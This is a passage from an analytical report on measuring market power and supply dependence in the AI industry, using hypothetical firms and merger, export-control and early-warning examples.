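Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) built the largest public map of such relationships in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*. They ran monthly Google searches about 36 large model providers, starting from November 2022, and used a language model to extract relationships from more than 13,000 documents. The map covers about 9,700 organisations, or roughly 4,500 without those that rarely appear. It can reveal things that a table of market shares can't, such as suppliers several steps away from the user and loops in which companies invest in one another.

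Cen and colleagues acknowledge that public documents leave out private deals and that their coverage is best around the large model providers. Both problems would affect D. Few of a pump maker's deals are reported, so a filter that removes rarely mentioned organisations might delete D. The number of articles about a relationship is also a poor guide to its importance, since companies publicise the partnerships they want people to notice.

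Missing agreements are therefore not a random sample, so a researcher can't safely fill the gaps with averages from the known ones. It would be better to calculate how much the result would change if the most worrying plausible agreement existed. If a secret deal between A and B would reverse the conclusion, the researcher can ask both companies to deny it in writing, or leave the question to a regulator that can demand their contracts.

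### Choosing a measure for a decision

The HHI is a sensible first measure in merger review. If B bought C, the index would rise by 600 points, to 5,200. But the merged company would have 40 per cent of the votes on the standard, enough to block any proposal from A. The authority would have to decide whether leaving customers with fewer suppliers matters more than reducing A's control over the standard.

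It would be more dangerous for D to buy C, but the HHI would stay at 4,600 because D has no share of the market. D could then refuse to sell pumps to A and B and leave C as the only supplier. When a company buys one of its customers, the authority needs to estimate what the other customers would lose if the company cut them off.

For *export policy*, the main measure is the cut-off loss over time, counted by country. Akimitsu argues that competition authorities can't reach the most concentrated steps in AI's supply chain, because many of them are foreign or state-controlled. A merger review can't create a second manufacturer of EUV machines or make a foreign government share its refineries. Governments use export controls and subsidies instead.

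A government that could block exports of D's pumps would want to know how much the target would lose each month, how much D would lose in sales, and how soon a rival factory would open. The ban might make the factory open sooner by guaranteeing it customers. Buyers can adapt quickly when they have a workable alternative. Cobalt-free batteries rose from about 10 per cent of the electric-vehicle market in 2020 to more than 55 per cent in 2025, according to Akimitsu.

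The importing country should check who makes the alternative. Battery makers can replace mined graphite with synthetic graphite, but China makes between 91 and 94 per cent of battery-grade synthetic graphite, a larger share than it has of mined graphite. Switching would therefore increase the country's dependence on China.

Market shares are little use for decisions about a company's safeguards. To protect against misuse by insiders, A needs to know the smallest group of employees who could remove the safeguards from its model, and whether anyone else would notice. To decide whether to hold back a risky feature, A needs to know the expected delay before a rival releases one. A two-month delay is enough if hospitals need six weeks to prepare for the feature, but if they need six months, A's restraint achieves little unless B waits too.

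An *early warning* system has to detect change, so it should use the same measures and the same scale every year. Rescaling from 0 to 1 each year can hide that change. Suppose the loss from a withdrawal by D rises from 25 to 75 per cent over two years because another pump maker closes. D has the highest value in both years, so its rescaled score stays at 1.00. A's score falls from 0.80 to 0.25, although nothing about A has changed. In the equally weighted composite, D stays at 0.50 and A drops from 0.90 to 0.62, so a reader would conclude that power had become less concentrated.

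Reporting the percentage of service lost, without rescaling, avoids this problem. Each measure should have its own alarm level, so that an improvement in one can't cancel out a decline in another. The measures should cover people as well as companies, for example by counting how many officials would have to refuse an order before it failed. An alarm can still go off for a harmless reason, so the response should be to investigate the measure that triggered it.
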